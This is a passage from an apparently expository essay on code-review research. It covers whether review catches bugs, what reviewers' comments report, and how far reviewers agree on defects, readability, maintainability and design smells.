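The paper's own counts for Android imply 26 percent of unreviewed commits, so the 17 percent figure is doubtful, but the difference is in the same direction either way. In LibreOffice and Scilab, the reviewed commits were somewhat larger than the unreviewed ones, so the tendency to blame large commits can't explain the gap in those projects, though it might explain part of the gap in Android.

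A cruder tracing rule produces a much higher escape rate. Rahman and colleagues labelled a file as having an escaped bug if the next pull request to touch it included a commit to that file whose message contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail". They didn't check whether the fix concerned the lines in the earlier change, and they don't claim that their labels are ground truth. Under this rule, 57 percent of files had an escaped bug, compared with 3 to 5 percent of reviewed commits in Bavota and Russo's data. The units differ, and Rahman and colleagues counted only files that someone later modified, which raises the figure. Still, the gap is so wide that an escape rate is close to meaningless without the rule that produced it.

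Their comparison between files is less sensitive to this problem, as long as labelling errors are equally common at every position. The rate of later fixes was 56.7 percent for files in first position and 61.5 percent for files in thirtieth. This relationship is very weak, and the difference is much smaller than the one between 61 and 36 percent for the boundary mistake in the experiment. Either position matters little for most real bugs, or the crude labels hide most of its effect.

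### Whether review finds bugs

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka and colleagues argue that reviews often don't find functional problems serious enough to block a change, which is a weaker claim than the title. Only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability. Czerwonka and colleagues weigh this against the time reviews take. Developers spent about six hours a week reviewing, and a change typically waited about a day for approval.

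A low share of comments about bugs is compatible with the reduction in bugs that Bavota and Russo reported. Suppose 100 changes contain 20 bugs, and reviewers leave 40 comments, six of which each identify a different bug. Only 15 percent of the comments concern bugs, but the reviewers have caught 30 percent of the bugs, and 14 get through. The share of comments about bugs also depends on how many other comments reviewers leave, so it doesn't measure how many bugs they catch.

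It is unclear whether review caused the difference that Bavota and Russo found. If review explains the whole gap in LibreOffice, where a typical reviewed commit had one reviewer, then reviewers stopped about half of the commits that would have introduced bugs. That is possible, since about half of Fregnan and colleagues' participants found each planted bug. But reviewers in the test-first experiment found a third or less of the production bugs.

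Other differences between reviewed and unreviewed commits could account for some of the gap. Developers may take more care over code they know a colleague will read, which would be a benefit of review even if the reviewer found nothing. They may also skip review when they are in a hurry, and hurried code may have more bugs. If a project reviewed more of its changes as time went on, its reviewed commits would be newer, and users would have had less time to find their bugs. Bavota and Russo didn't assign commits to review at random, so their data can't separate these explanations.

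The evidence on participation is also thin. Reviewed commits that induced bugs had slightly fewer reviewers on average than those that did not in LibreOffice (1.08 against 1.28) and Scilab, but there was no difference in Android. An earlier study by McIntosh and colleagues, which Bavota and Russo set out to extend, had found more post-release fixes in components whose changes had received less review or less participation. On security flaws, Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects in which review reduced security bugs, and a study of the Chromium browser whose results contradict the view that more review and more reviewers help.

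In Bavota and Russo's data, the number of comments didn't differ significantly between commits that induced bugs and those that didn't. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, and took this as a sign that visible review activity doesn't necessarily prevent defects. But complicated files tend to get more comments, and they are likely to have more bugs to begin with. Reviewers could remove many bugs from these files and still leave as many as there are in simple files that nobody commented on.

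## What review comments report and whether other reviewers confirm it

Most of the problems that reviewers report do not affect what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius found this both at a company and in a university course. At the company, which makes engineering-design software, Mäntylä observed and recorded nine review meetings and listed 388 defects that the reviewers raised. Another 371 came from the course, in which 87 students reviewed 23 Java classes averaging about 190 lines. Excluding mistaken reports, 77 percent of the industrial defects and 85 percent of the students' were maintainability issues.

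Because code authors sometimes ignore comments and sometimes make changes that nobody asked for, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, classified what authors changed during review. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a Java toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular simulator written mostly in C. Maintainability accounted for 81 percent of the changes in a random sample of ConQAT tasks, 75 percent in ConQAT's 100 most recent tasks, and 69 percent in GROMACS.

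These percentages are close, given how much the projects differ, but a few large tasks strongly influence them. One task supplied 93 of the 216 GROMACS changes, and another 208 of the 892 in the random ConQAT sample. The split of roughly 75 to 25 between maintainability issues and functional defects is more credible because it recurs across studies. Siy and Votta, whose earlier result Mäntylä and Lassenius set out to check, found 60 percent maintainability issues, 18 percent functional defects and 22 percent false positives, or 77 percent maintainability issues excluding false positives. Maintainability issues made up more than half of the defects in seven of the eight data sets that Mäntylä and Lassenius compared, though the share varied a lot.

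These results don't show that code contains three maintainability issues for every functional defect, because reviewers may miss more of one kind than the other. If a change contains ten of each, and reviewers notice nine of the maintainability issues and three of the functional defects, their comments will split 75 to 25. Testing before review also shifts the ratio, because it removes functional defects but not bad names. In both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings, developers had tested their code before review.

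### How much of it concerns design

Mäntylä and Lassenius divided maintainability issues into three groups.

| Group | Typical issues | Share in industrial reviews | Share in student reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Vague names, missing or wrong comments, a method that should be private | About a third | Almost half |
| Visual representation | Indentation, blank lines | About 10% | About 10% |
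| Structure | Code in the wrong module, dead code, a needlessly complicated solution | 55% | 44% |

Design judgments fall under structural issues. In the industrial reviews, 77 percent of the real defects were maintainability issues and 55 percent of those were structural, so structural issues made up about 42 percent of all real defects. The figure for the student reviews was about 37 percent. Design issues made up at most these shares, because the structural group also includes unused variables and uncalled functions, which leave little room for disagreement.

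Within the structural group, Mäntylä and Lassenius use "solution approach" for cases where the reviewer wants a different solution. The changes range from swapping one function call for another to rethinking the whole implementation. Even here, reviewers can check some of the claims. If a program sorts one list with quicksort and another with heapsort, a reviewer can demonstrate that the two pieces of code do the same job, although they look nothing alike. Whether an array would serve better than a more elaborate data structure is more often a matter of opinion. Mäntylä and Lassenius knew of no earlier software-engineering research on such issues.

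Industrial reviewers raised larger design questions than students did. They more often asked to move functionality elsewhere and occasionally asked for new classes to keep the software easy to extend, which no student did. Students more often commented on individual statements. The company held design reviews before coding, so these issues remained despite an earlier check. Mäntylä and Lassenius attributed the difference to the size and complexity of the company's products, each of which had more than a million lines of code. If they are right, studies of short, self-contained programs will understate how often design comes up in real reviews.

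Much of the rest concerns neither function nor design. In Beller and colleagues' data, the most common changes were to code comments (about 20 percent) and names (about 10 percent).

### Whether people agree on the kind of problem

All of these percentages depend on someone assigning each finding to a category. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, tested whether two people choose the same category. They used records from a German company that was building a data-analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Two people inspected each piece of code, and one of them had written it. Each read it alone, wrote down the defects, and assigned every defect to one of 11 classes, such as interface, memory, naming conventions or understandability. Their individual forms record independent opinions because the two met only afterwards, to decide which defects were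 real and settle on a final class.

El Emam and Wieczorek could compare those opinions only for defects that both people had found. These were 99 of 432 defects (23 percent) for one pair of inspectors and 24 percent of 173 for the other. The researchers attributed the low overlap to the inspectors specialising in different types of defect. That may be so, but two inspectors with no specialism who each found 37 percent of the defects would also have an overlap of 23 percent.

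They concluded that the classification was generally repeatable. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe the kappas as similar to the 0.79 they reached on their own scheme. But the inspectors often confused the "assignment" and "data" classes, so Mäntylä and Lassenius merged these in their scheme.

The three quarters of defects that only one inspector found could still have been harder to classify, so El Emam and Wieczorek simulated the missing opinions. For example, if an inspector had labelled half of the defects whose final class was "function" as "checking", the simulation gave the "function" defects that inspector had missed the label "checking" half the time. They ran it 1,000 times to see how often kappa would drop to 0.6, their threshold for good agreement. The simulation corrects for a different mix of classes among the missed defects. It can't correct for missed defects that are more ambiguous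 than others in the same class, because it assumes that inspectors would label them the way they labelled the defects they found.

Beller and colleagues ran a harder test, because some of the people they compared hadn't designed the scheme. Four people, including two developers from the projects, classified 100 changes, and the researchers compared each person's answers with their own.

| What the raters decided | Kappa |
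| --- | --- |
| Detailed type of change | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Functional or maintainability | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Whether a review comment had triggered the change | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The raters agreed best on the question they could answer from the review record. At least one rater reached a kappa of only 0.5 on whether a change affects behaviour, although that question sounds almost as factual. If the sample had the usual 75 to 25 split, a kappa of 0.5 means disagreement on nearly one change in five.

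The boundary is hard to draw, as it was for the empty-list crash in `average`, because a check for an empty list changes the program's behaviour only if an empty list can reach that line. Siy and Votta counted checks for impossible situations as maintainability issues, which Mäntylä and Lassenius thought unusual. Mäntylä and Lassenius, like Beller and colleagues, chose "functional" when in doubt, so this rule can't have inflated the maintainability share. The overall split is also more reliable than any single label, since errors in one direction partly cancel errors in the other.

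### Whether people agree that it is real

Two people can agree that a comment describes a memory leak without agreeing that the leak exists. Project records provide some evidence on whether people agree that a reported problem is real. In ConQAT, authors and reviewers dropped 7 percent of review suggestions in one sample and 9 percent in the other. In GROMACS, they dropped 35 percent.

A dropped suggestion may still be right. The author and reviewer may agree that a name is poor but decide that changing it isn't worth the trouble. They also decide together, so the record doesn't contain two separate opinions. But the gap between the projects is large, and familiarity may explain part of it. ConQAT had five active reviewers, and some of its developers had worked together for more than eight years. GROMACS had 13 reviewers, and its team was more spread out.

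ConQAT also provides some evidence that reviewers can come to share standards. Beller and colleagues analysed 973 of its tasks and found that the identity of the reviewer didn't significantly affect how many changes the author made. The developers they interviewed attributed this to their long collaboration. In the Lucent inspections, by contrast, some reviewers always raised style issues and others never did. But similar numbers of changes don't show that ConQAT's reviewers would have asked for the same ones, and the result comes from one small team.

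For *CR-Bench-v2*, three experts (two software engineers and a technical director) independently judged the same 60 comments from an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each comment concerned a past pull request that had introduced a known bug. A comment counted as a "bug hit" if it identified that bug, a "valid suggestion" if it was sound but about something else, and "noise" otherwise.

Published agreement between pairs of experts ranges from 48 to 75 percent. Together with the benchmark's other agreement figures, this range implies that all three experts chose the same label for 29 comments and split two to one on the other 31. The same expert was in the majority in every split, so the "human majority" label always matched that expert's label. On average, a pair agreed on about 66 percent of the comments. With three labels, the chance agreement used in Fleiss' kappa is at least 33 percent,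 so kappa can't have been higher than about 0.48.

Part of the difficulty is that the three labels combine the question of whether a comment concerns the known bug with the question of whether it is useful. One comment on the Django web framework, whose published label is "noise", warned that some of the new syntax would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7. That claim is easy to check, but the comment is useful only if the project still meant to support those versions.

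The benchmark's AI judges also differed mainly over usefulness. Three models assessed the same set of comments from a reviewer built on GPT-5-mini. They put the share of useful comments at 37, 75 and 96 percent, but the share of known bugs the comments identified at 21, 23 and 26 percent. The judges could compare each comment with a written description of the known bug, but had nothing comparable for usefulness. These results may not apply to human reviewers, and similar totals can hide disagreement about individual comments.

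Sixty comments are enough to show that these experts often disagreed, but too few to measure precisely how often. The lowest pair's 48 percent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The comments all came from one AI reviewer and the experts from one company, so other reviewers' comments might be easier or harder to judge.

The five specialists who judged findings for *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* disagreed even more, with a kappa of 0.13. The findings concerned CardDemo, a demonstration credit-card application written in COBOL. Developers who replace such a program need a specification of what it does. The researchers used a language model to ask questions about the program's behaviour and check whether the specification gave the same answers as the code. A finding was a question on which the answers differed, usually because the specification left something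 out. Each specialist saw the question, both answers and links to the source, and chose "genuine", "false positive" or "unable to determine".

A majority of the specialists confirmed 15 of the 24 findings and rejected seven, and two were tied. All five specialists gave a definite answer on 18 findings. They were unanimous on six of these, and the reported agreement of 0.611 implies that, of the other 12, one split four to one and eleven split three to two. If the five had voted independently, with the same overall tendency to say "genuine", the expected result would be about two unanimous votes, seven splits of four to one and nine of three to two. The kappa of 0.13 is therefore an average over findings on which the specialists agreed completely and findings on which they mostly split as evenly as five people can.

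Whether the specialists agreed depended largely on the subject of the finding. Seven findings concerned the content of records and the rules for handling them, such as which fields a user could edit. These received 34 "genuine" votes out of 35 and included all six unanimous results. Ten concerned navigation and screens, and their votes split 24 to 24, with two abstentions. The specialists disagreed about how much of the old interface the new system should keep. A specification that omits the old screen sequence isn't defective if the new system will have a different interface.

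Kappa for the seven data findings alone would be slightly below zero, although the specialists almost all agreed on them. This is the kappa paradox again. Nearly every vote was "genuine", so the agreement expected by chance and the actual agreement are both about 94 percent.

The specialists' general ability doesn't explain the low overall kappa, since three of the five reached a kappa of 0.77 when judging which questions were relevant to the business. The overall kappa may be lower because the researchers used a model to remove findings that rested on a wrong answer about the code before they drew the sample. Reviewers might have rejected many of those unanimously, and removing them left findings that were more alike, which tends to reduce kappa.

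Seven findings in one group and ten in the other are too few to estimate reliably how much a finding's subject affects the votes. The researchers also formed the groups after seeing the votes, and the five votes on each finding aren't independent. But the difference between 34 votes out of 35 and an even split is too large to dismiss as noise in the voting.

### What makes a report easy to confirm

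To confirm that a program is faulty, a reviewer needs to know what the program does and what it ought to do. Running the program answers only the first question. Consider three comments on the faulty `average` function from earlier:

- "Given 2, 4 and 6, it returns 2." Anyone can run it and see this, and anyone who knows what an average is expects 4.
- "It crashes on an empty list." Anyone can reproduce the crash, but whether it matters depends on the function's callers.
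- "It should use the built-in `sum`." Nobody disputes the facts, and running the program doesn't help. The reviewers have to decide whether the change is worth making.

The CardDemo data findings resemble the first comment, because the specialists all expected the new system to keep those rules. The navigation findings and the Python warning resemble the second. The old screens' behavior was a matter of fact, but the specialists disagreed about whether it still mattered.

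This complicates the claim that reviewers agree about functional defects, because navigation is functional behaviour and the specialists were almost evenly divided on it. Reviewers can be expected to agree on a functional defect when they have the same understanding of what the program should do, either because it is obvious or because someone has written it down. Two reviewers with different ideas of the requirements can see the same output from a program and reach opposite conclusions. *Fidelity Probes* reports a related confusion in its own study. In some cases the specialists judged whether the document was complete, while the model that checked the findings judged whether the reported defect followed from the evidence. The paper concludes that raters need to be asked both questions explicitly.

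The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because none of these researchers gave reviewers matched reports, some with a reproducible failure and a stated requirement and some without, and compared how often the reviewers agreed on each kind. The closest comparisons are the 17 CardDemo findings and the AI judges' totals.

Reviewers can also misjudge claims that can be checked. While assessing the relevance of questions, the three CardDemo specialists could flag wrong answers, and they flagged six. A model that later reviewed the code rejected all six flags and found an error in a limit (500 against 501) that none of the specialists had reported. The model may have been wrong in some of these cases. The researchers attribute several of the flags partly to the material given to the specialists, which lacked some of the relevant code or pointed to it imprecisely.

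## Agreement on readability, maintainability and design

A reviewer who finds code hard to read, or thinks a class does too much, can't prove it by pointing to a wrong output. Researchers therefore ask several people to score the same code and measure how closely the scores match. The agreement coefficients range from about 0.8 to zero, depending on the question.

### Readability

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010), 120 people, mostly computer science students, scored 100 Java snippets from 1 (very unreadable) to 5 (very readable). Each snippet had about three simple statements and a few surrounding lines. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) reports that one person's scores in this data set typically had a correlation of about 0.5 with the group's mean scores, and gives the same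 figure for a larger data set by Jonathan Dorn.

Two individuals agree much less than that. The mean of 120 people's ratings is almost free of personal quirks, so if the raters are about equally reliable, the correlation between two people is the square of one person's correlation with the mean, here 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Two raters with that correlation would put a random pair of snippets in the same order about 58 percent of the time (assuming bell-shaped scores and no ties), compared with 50 percent by chance. Buse and Weimer also built a program that predicted readability judgments better than the average human did, which is less surprising given how poorly one human predicts the others.

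In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) describe a few lines of parser code from this data set, with names such as `jj_scanpos`, that some people scored 5 and others 1. They suspect that the first group liked the code's brevity and the second disliked its layout and names. To see how well one label per snippet could serve individual readers, they counted scores of 1 and 2 as "unreadable", 3 as "neutral" and 4 and 5 as "readable". A program that always gave a snippet its most common label would, on average, correctly predict only 49 percent of a person's "unreadable" verdicts. In a second data set, where nine students rated 200 Java methods, it would correctly predict 42 percent.

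Those raters were mostly students. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues instead asked working programmers to rate code written by AI. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo solve programming puzzles in Java and kept 120 solutions that ran and had at most 50 lines. To give raters a common idea of readability, they first interviewed 15 developers and reduced the answers to 12 aspects, such as nesting, naming and whether the code's goal is clear. In the survey, 390 Java programmers each scored about seven snippets on these aspects and marked each snippet as readable or not.

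Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 overall, with 0.04 for beginners, 0.10 for intermediate programmers and 0.16 for advanced ones. As in earlier cases, the coefficient looks worse than the raw agreement because one label is common. Most raters called 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, and the other 11 had no clear majority. If three quarters of the individual votes were "readable", two programmers would have given the same answer about 68 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent by chance. The rise with experience is plausible, but the figure for beginners is imprecise because only 36 participants described themselves as beginners, which would give about two beginner ratings per snippet.

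### One rater or the average of ten

Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) found much higher agreement in their follow-up, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*. Ten Java developers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, scored 30 of the AI-written snippets on five-point scales. All ten had contributed to the same codebase. The intraclass correlation for readability was 0.78, and most of the 12 aspects also had values that are moderate or good under Koo and Li's guideline. Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute the agreement mainly to the developers' shared background. They add that the many missing ratings may have been a problem in their first survey, since each participant had seen only a fraction of the snippets.

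They don't state whether 0.78 describes a single developer or the average of all ten, and the difference is large. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of an average of *k* raters into the reliability of one:

$$r_1=\frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k}$$

If 0.78 is the reliability of the ten-person average, one developer's reliability is 0.78 / (10 − 9 × 0.78), or 0.26.

| Aspect | Published intraclass correlation | Value for one developer, if the published figure is for the average of ten |
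| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical separation of functionality | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Nesting | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Overall readability | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Conformity to style guides | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Naming | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Familiar code patterns | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Balance of coloured blocks on screen | −0.03 | 0 |

The earlier data make the ten-person reading more likely. A single-rater value of 0.26 is almost exactly the 0.25 that Buse and Weimer's ratings imply. It also fits the first survey, which found 0.14. If two people's opinions correlate at 0.26 and both turn them into yes or no at the same cut-off, the coefficient drops to between 0.13 and 0.17, depending on how many snippets they call readable.

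On this reading, developers who share a codebase agree about as much as developers who don't, and nearly all of the increase from 0.14 to 0.78 comes from averaging and a finer scale. If 0.78 is instead a single-rater figure, sharing a codebase greatly increased agreement, and the average of the ten raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.97. The raw scores would show which reading is correct.

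Even on the less favorable interpretation, the average of the ten developers' ratings is useful, because another ten like them would rank the snippets in much the same order. But an author who hears from only one of them that a function is hard to read learns little about what the next reader will think.

The order of the aspects in the table is also unexpected. The developers agreed less on names and style than on structure, although names and style are usually thought of as the small, settled matters of code review. The ranking may not hold for a system of a million lines, because structure is fairly simple in a program of under 50 lines, where a glance shows whether everything sits in one deeply nested block.

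### Maintainability

Professionals also differ when they judge whole classes from real products. In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020), 70 software analysts, developers and researchers rated 519 Java classes from nine projects, four of them commercial. At least three people rated each class, choosing one of four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" for each of five statements: the code is easy to read, its meaning is clear, it is complex, it should be split up, and overall it is maintainable.

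Among the 2,872 pairs of ratings of the same class, 73.4 percent differed on at least one of the five statements. This figure overstates the disagreement, since a pair had to match on all five answers to count as agreeing. If answers to the statements were independent, two people who matched 77 percent of the time on each would still differ on at least one in 73 percent of cases. The total distance between two ratings is a better indicator. It exceeded five points, an average of more than one step per statement, in 17.2 percent of pairs and ten points in 1.2 percent.

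Two experts gave one class nearly opposite scores, with a total distance of 13 out of a possible 15. The class mixed simple and complex methods, and it had poor variable names but good documentation. Schnappinger and colleagues could find arguments for both sides on every statement.

These percentages aren't corrected for chance, which matters because 78 percent of the classes ended up with a favourable label.

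The experts seem to have disagreed mostly about a class's particular strengths and weaknesses, and less about how to weigh them, as when one expert forgives a long class because it is clear and another doesn't. Schnappinger and colleagues found 765 pairs of ratings that matched on all five statements and only 24 that matched on the first four but differed on overall maintainability. So experts who agreed on the first four statements also agreed on overall maintainability 97 percent of the time. Many of these pairs were probably for plainly good classes, though, where differences in weighting wouldn't show.

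### Code smells and design

Programmers use the term "code smell" (or "design smell") for a feature of the code's structure that suggests a design problem without making the program wrong. Feature envy is a smell in which a method seems more interested in another class's data than in its own:

```python
class Invoice:
    def shipping_label(self, customer):
        return f"{customer.name}, {customer.street}, {customer.city}"
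```

If a method in `Invoice` formats a shipping label using only the customer's data, a reviewer might ask the author to move it to `Customer`. Another reviewer might object that `Customer` should not contain code for formatting shipping labels.

In *Software Evolvability* (Mäntylä, 2009), students judged whether methods suffered from feature envy, were too long or took too many parameters, and whether they should be refactored (restructured). Mäntylä measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters rank the methods in the same order and near 0 if their rankings have nothing in common. With this many raters, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of raters, so it can be compared with the single-rater values above. He also tested how well simple code metrics, such as the number of lines, predicted the students' answers.

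| Question | Evaluators | Kendall's W | Variation in answers that code metrics explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the method take too many parameters? | 46 | 0.82 | Over 70% |
| Is the method too long? | 46 | 0.78 | Over 70% |
| Does it show feature envy? | 44 | 0.24 | 10% |
| Should someone refactor it? (first experiment) | 45 | 0.35 | 32% |
| Should someone refactor it? (second experiment) | 36 | 0.40 | 26% |

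The students agreed well on the two smells they could detect by counting. The number of lines best predicted "too long", and the number of parameters best predicted "too many parameters". The students agreed much less on where a method belongs and whether to change it. A single agreement figure for maintainability would hide that difference.

Mäntylä thought it too early to generalise, and he discusses an older experiment by Ben Shneiderman that fits less well. Four programmers rated each program. They agreed most about the choice of algorithm, comprehensibility and ease of modification, none of which can be counted, and least about layout, independence from a particular machine or compiler, and the quality of the high-level design.

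Agreement on design was lowest in *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* (Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues, 2021). A god class controls too much of a system and has too many variables and too much code. A good design would spread that logic across several classes. In an online survey that provided short definitions of both smells, 92 people from 20 countries labelled each of five classes from Apache Lucene, an open-source search library, as a god class, feature envy, both or neither.

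Fleiss' kappa did not differ significantly from zero for either smell. After Alkharabsheh and colleagues removed the 19 people with no experience of design smells, kappa for god classes was significant but only 0.019, so which class people were judging hardly affected their votes. If about half of the votes were "god class", the share of such votes typically varied by only about seven percentage points between classes.

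This result doesn't prove that people can't recognise a god class. Participants judged only five classes, and if these were similar or all borderline, kappa would be low however sensible the judges were. Participants may also have rushed, as about 80 percent took less than the suggested 25 minutes and some took less than five. European evaluators were the only subgroup that stood out, with a kappa of 0.18 for god classes, but Alkharabsheh and colleagues ran more than 100 such tests, so some would have been significant by chance.

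They also ran five tools that detect smells automatically on 12,587 classes from 24 projects. All five flagged the same class as a god class only 24 times, and one tool, JDeodorant, flagged 856 classes that none of the others did. In an earlier comparison, though, inCode and inFusion flagged exactly the same classes, and iPlasma came very close. These three tools originated in the same Romanian research group.

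The tools help to explain human disagreement because a program gives the same result each time it analyzes the same code. If two programs give different results for a class, the cause must be the definitions and thresholds their developers chose. The differences nearly vanished when the developers used the same definitions and thresholds.

### Where the disagreement comes from

People differ in their definitions too, but also in other ways, and a simple model helps to keep these apart. Suppose the score that reviewer *i* gives to snippet *j* is

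$$s_{ij}=m_j+b_i+t_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the quality everyone agrees on, and *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general. The term *t* is the reviewer's lasting personal opinion of this snippet, and *e* is noise, which would change if the reviewer scored the snippet again next week.

The correlation between two reviewers is the variance of *m* divided by the combined variance of *m*, *t* and *e*. The correlation between a reviewer's scores and their own scores a week later has the same denominator, but its numerator is the combined variance of *m* and *t*. If the first correlation were 0.25 and the second 0.60, then 25 percent of the variation would be shared judgment (*m*), 35 percent lasting personal opinion (*t*) and 40 percent noise (*e*). The 0.60 is invented, and measuring the real value would require people to rate the same snippets twice.

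**Different use of the scale.** The term *b* separates strict reviewers from generous ones. It doesn't affect correlations or Kendall's W, so it can't explain why two of Buse and Weimer's raters had a correlation of only about 0.25, or why W for the refactoring decision was below 0.4. It does affect yes-or-no answers and the distances between Schnappinger and colleagues' experts, so some of those distances may only reflect differences in strictness. A team can remove much of this effect by agreeing on a few example functions for each score, or by asking reviewers which of two versions is better.

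Vitale and colleagues estimated how often individual raters contradicted themselves, without having anyone rate the same snippet twice. From each of two data sets, they drew 384 random pairs of different snippets, with both snippets in a pair scored by the same person. Two of the researchers independently judged whether anything in the code could explain the scores, even a reason they disagreed with, and a third broke ties. They found no explanation for 32 percent of the pairs in Buse and Weimer's data and 23 percent in the other set.

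These percentages could be too high because they may include mild inconsistencies. In the published example of a contradiction, one person scored two similar snippets "neutral" and "readable", which are only one label apart. The percentages could also be too low, because two random snippets usually differ in some way, so a judge looking for any possible reason for the scores to differ will often find one, even where the rater was careless.

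Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict a person's ratings from three examples of that person's own. It did slightly worse than an older kind of model trained only on other people's ratings. If people had strong and stable tastes, the examples should have given GPT-4o an advantage, so the result hints that the ratings are noisy. However, three examples may have been too few to reveal anyone's taste.

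Some disagreement comes from noise in people's own scores rather than differences of principle, and this noise limits how closely they can agree. If people's scores correlate at 0.60 with their own repeated scores, two people with the same taste would still correlate at only 0.60 with each other. Precise questions should help, since the answer to "Is any function longer than 40 lines?" depends less on mood than the answer to "Is this readable?"

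Agreement on readability seems to grow with training. A 2012 post on the programming blog The Shape of Code analyzed students' ratings of 100 code snippets. First-year students gave fairly similar ratings (a standard deviation below 1) to about 22 percent of the snippets, second-years to 51 percent and fourth-years to 62 percent. On those snippets alone, alpha was 0.21, 0.37 and 0.44, according to R-bloggers' copy of the post, *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students*. Each group was made up of different students, so part of the increase may come from students dropping out.

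Working together also seems to improve agreement. In Schnappinger and colleagues' study, only 9.9 percent of pairs within one company differed by more than five points, compared with 17.2 percent overall. Other groups of participants did not differ less, and the company's raters may also have known the type of software they were rating. Beller and colleagues found that ConQAT's reviewers, who had worked together for years, asked for similar amounts of change.

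Years of experience alone may not make developers agree more. In Mäntylä's controlled experiment, the students' backgrounds were not useful for predicting their judgments. In a company he studied, the two longest-serving developers, who had written much of the code, saw far fewer smells in it than the others did. Mäntylä suggests that they may have been attached to the code, understood it better, or grown used to it. Lead developers there also noticed problems in the class hierarchy that regular developers missed, while regular developers reported more duplicated code.

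Shared conventions reduce this kind of disagreement most directly. Where the convention is arbitrary, such as how to name a constant, a team loses nothing by picking one. But a difference in experience can mean that one reviewer knows something the other doesn't. In Mäntylä's refactoring experiment, only two of 36 evaluators spotted each of the more advanced problems, and they were among the most experienced. The other 34 had missed the problem, not considered and rejected the criticism. Taking the majority view would discard these valuable comments, whereas a short explanation from the two might have persuaded the rest.

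**Different forecasts.** Schnappinger and colleagues define maintainability as the estimated future effort of maintaining a class, so a rating is partly a prediction. Suppose a function calculates sales tax for two countries with a plain `if`. A reviewer who expects the company to sell in 20 countries by next year will want a table of rates that someone can extend without changing the code. A reviewer who expects it to stay in two will consider the table unnecessary. They can disagree about this even if they agree on every fact about the function and every principle of good design, and each is right if their forecast is right.

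The definition of feature envy has the same problem. Martin Fowler and his co-authors, who popularised the smell, allow exceptions for some standard designs. One of them, the Strategy pattern, keeps behaviour apart from the data it works on so that developers can swap behaviours. Whether this separation is worth the extra classes depends on whether anyone will ever want to make such a swap.

Conventions can't make reviewers agree on how the code will change, but a team can write down what it expects to build, much as a specification states the expected output. Some disagreement is still legitimate, because nobody knows which changes will come. None of the researchers above asked raters what changes they had in mind, so the share of design disagreement that comes from differing forecasts is unknown. The material they used probably understates it, because a rater looking at a puzzle solution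 or a single class has little reason to think about future features.

### Defects and design in the same review

The most direct test of the common claim that reviewers agree more on functional defects than on design would have the same reviewers judge both in the same code. None of the researchers above did that, so any comparison has to be made across different people, code and statistics, and the result doesn't favour the claim. The CardDemo specialists had a kappa of 0.13 when they judged whether reported mismatches between a specification and its program were genuine, and the programmers who rated AI-written snippets for readability had an alpha of 0.14. Mäntylä's students agreed far more than either group when asked whether a method was too long.

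The test-first experiment by Spadini and colleagues comes closest to a paired comparison, because the same reviewers looked for planted bugs and maintainability issues in the same code. Assuming equal, independent reviewers, the detection rates of those who read the production code first imply an overlap of about 20 percent on its bugs and 12 percent on its maintainability issues. This gap reflects only what reviewers noticed. Nobody showed them the issues they had missed and asked whether they accepted them, which is the important question for design.

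Researchers could have several reviewers read the same change independently, pool their comments on functional defects and design, and add some false ones of each kind. Each reviewer would then label every comment on their own. Repeating the labeling a few weeks later would measure how often reviewers change their own labels. For half of the design comments, reviewers could also get a note listing the features the team plans to add. If agreement rose only on those comments, part of the disagreement about design would have been about how the product will develop.

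## Disagreement over whether a change should be accepted

After commenting on a change, a reviewer still has to accept it or ask for more work. That verdict depends on which problems the reviewer noticed, how serious they consider each one, and how much they will tolerate. In a simple model, the reviewer gives each problem a weight and asks for more work if the total exceeds a personal threshold:

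$$\sum_{k\in N} w_k > T$$

*N* is the set of problems the reviewer noticed, *w* is the weight they give each problem, and *T* is their threshold. Suppose a change has no test for its new behaviour, duplicates a block of existing code and contains a vague name.

| Reviewer | Missing test | Duplicated code | Vague name | Total | Threshold | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | More work |
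| B | Not noticed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Accept |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Accept |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Accept |

Suppose reviewer A rejects a change because it lacks a test and duplicates code, while reviewers B, C and D approve it. B overlooked the missing test and would probably side with A if someone pointed it out. C thinks the duplication is harmless, and changing C's mind would take an argument about design. A and C's disagreement may come down to taste or to different expectations about the product. D agrees with A about everything in the code but is more lenient. The project's records would show the same approval from B, C and D.

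### Opposing scores in OpenStack and Qt

Gerrit, a web tool for code review, records verdicts as numbers. Any reviewer can give a patch +1 (looks good), 0 (no position) or −1 (needs work). Only a project's core reviewers can give +2, which approves the patch for merging, or −2, which blocks it.

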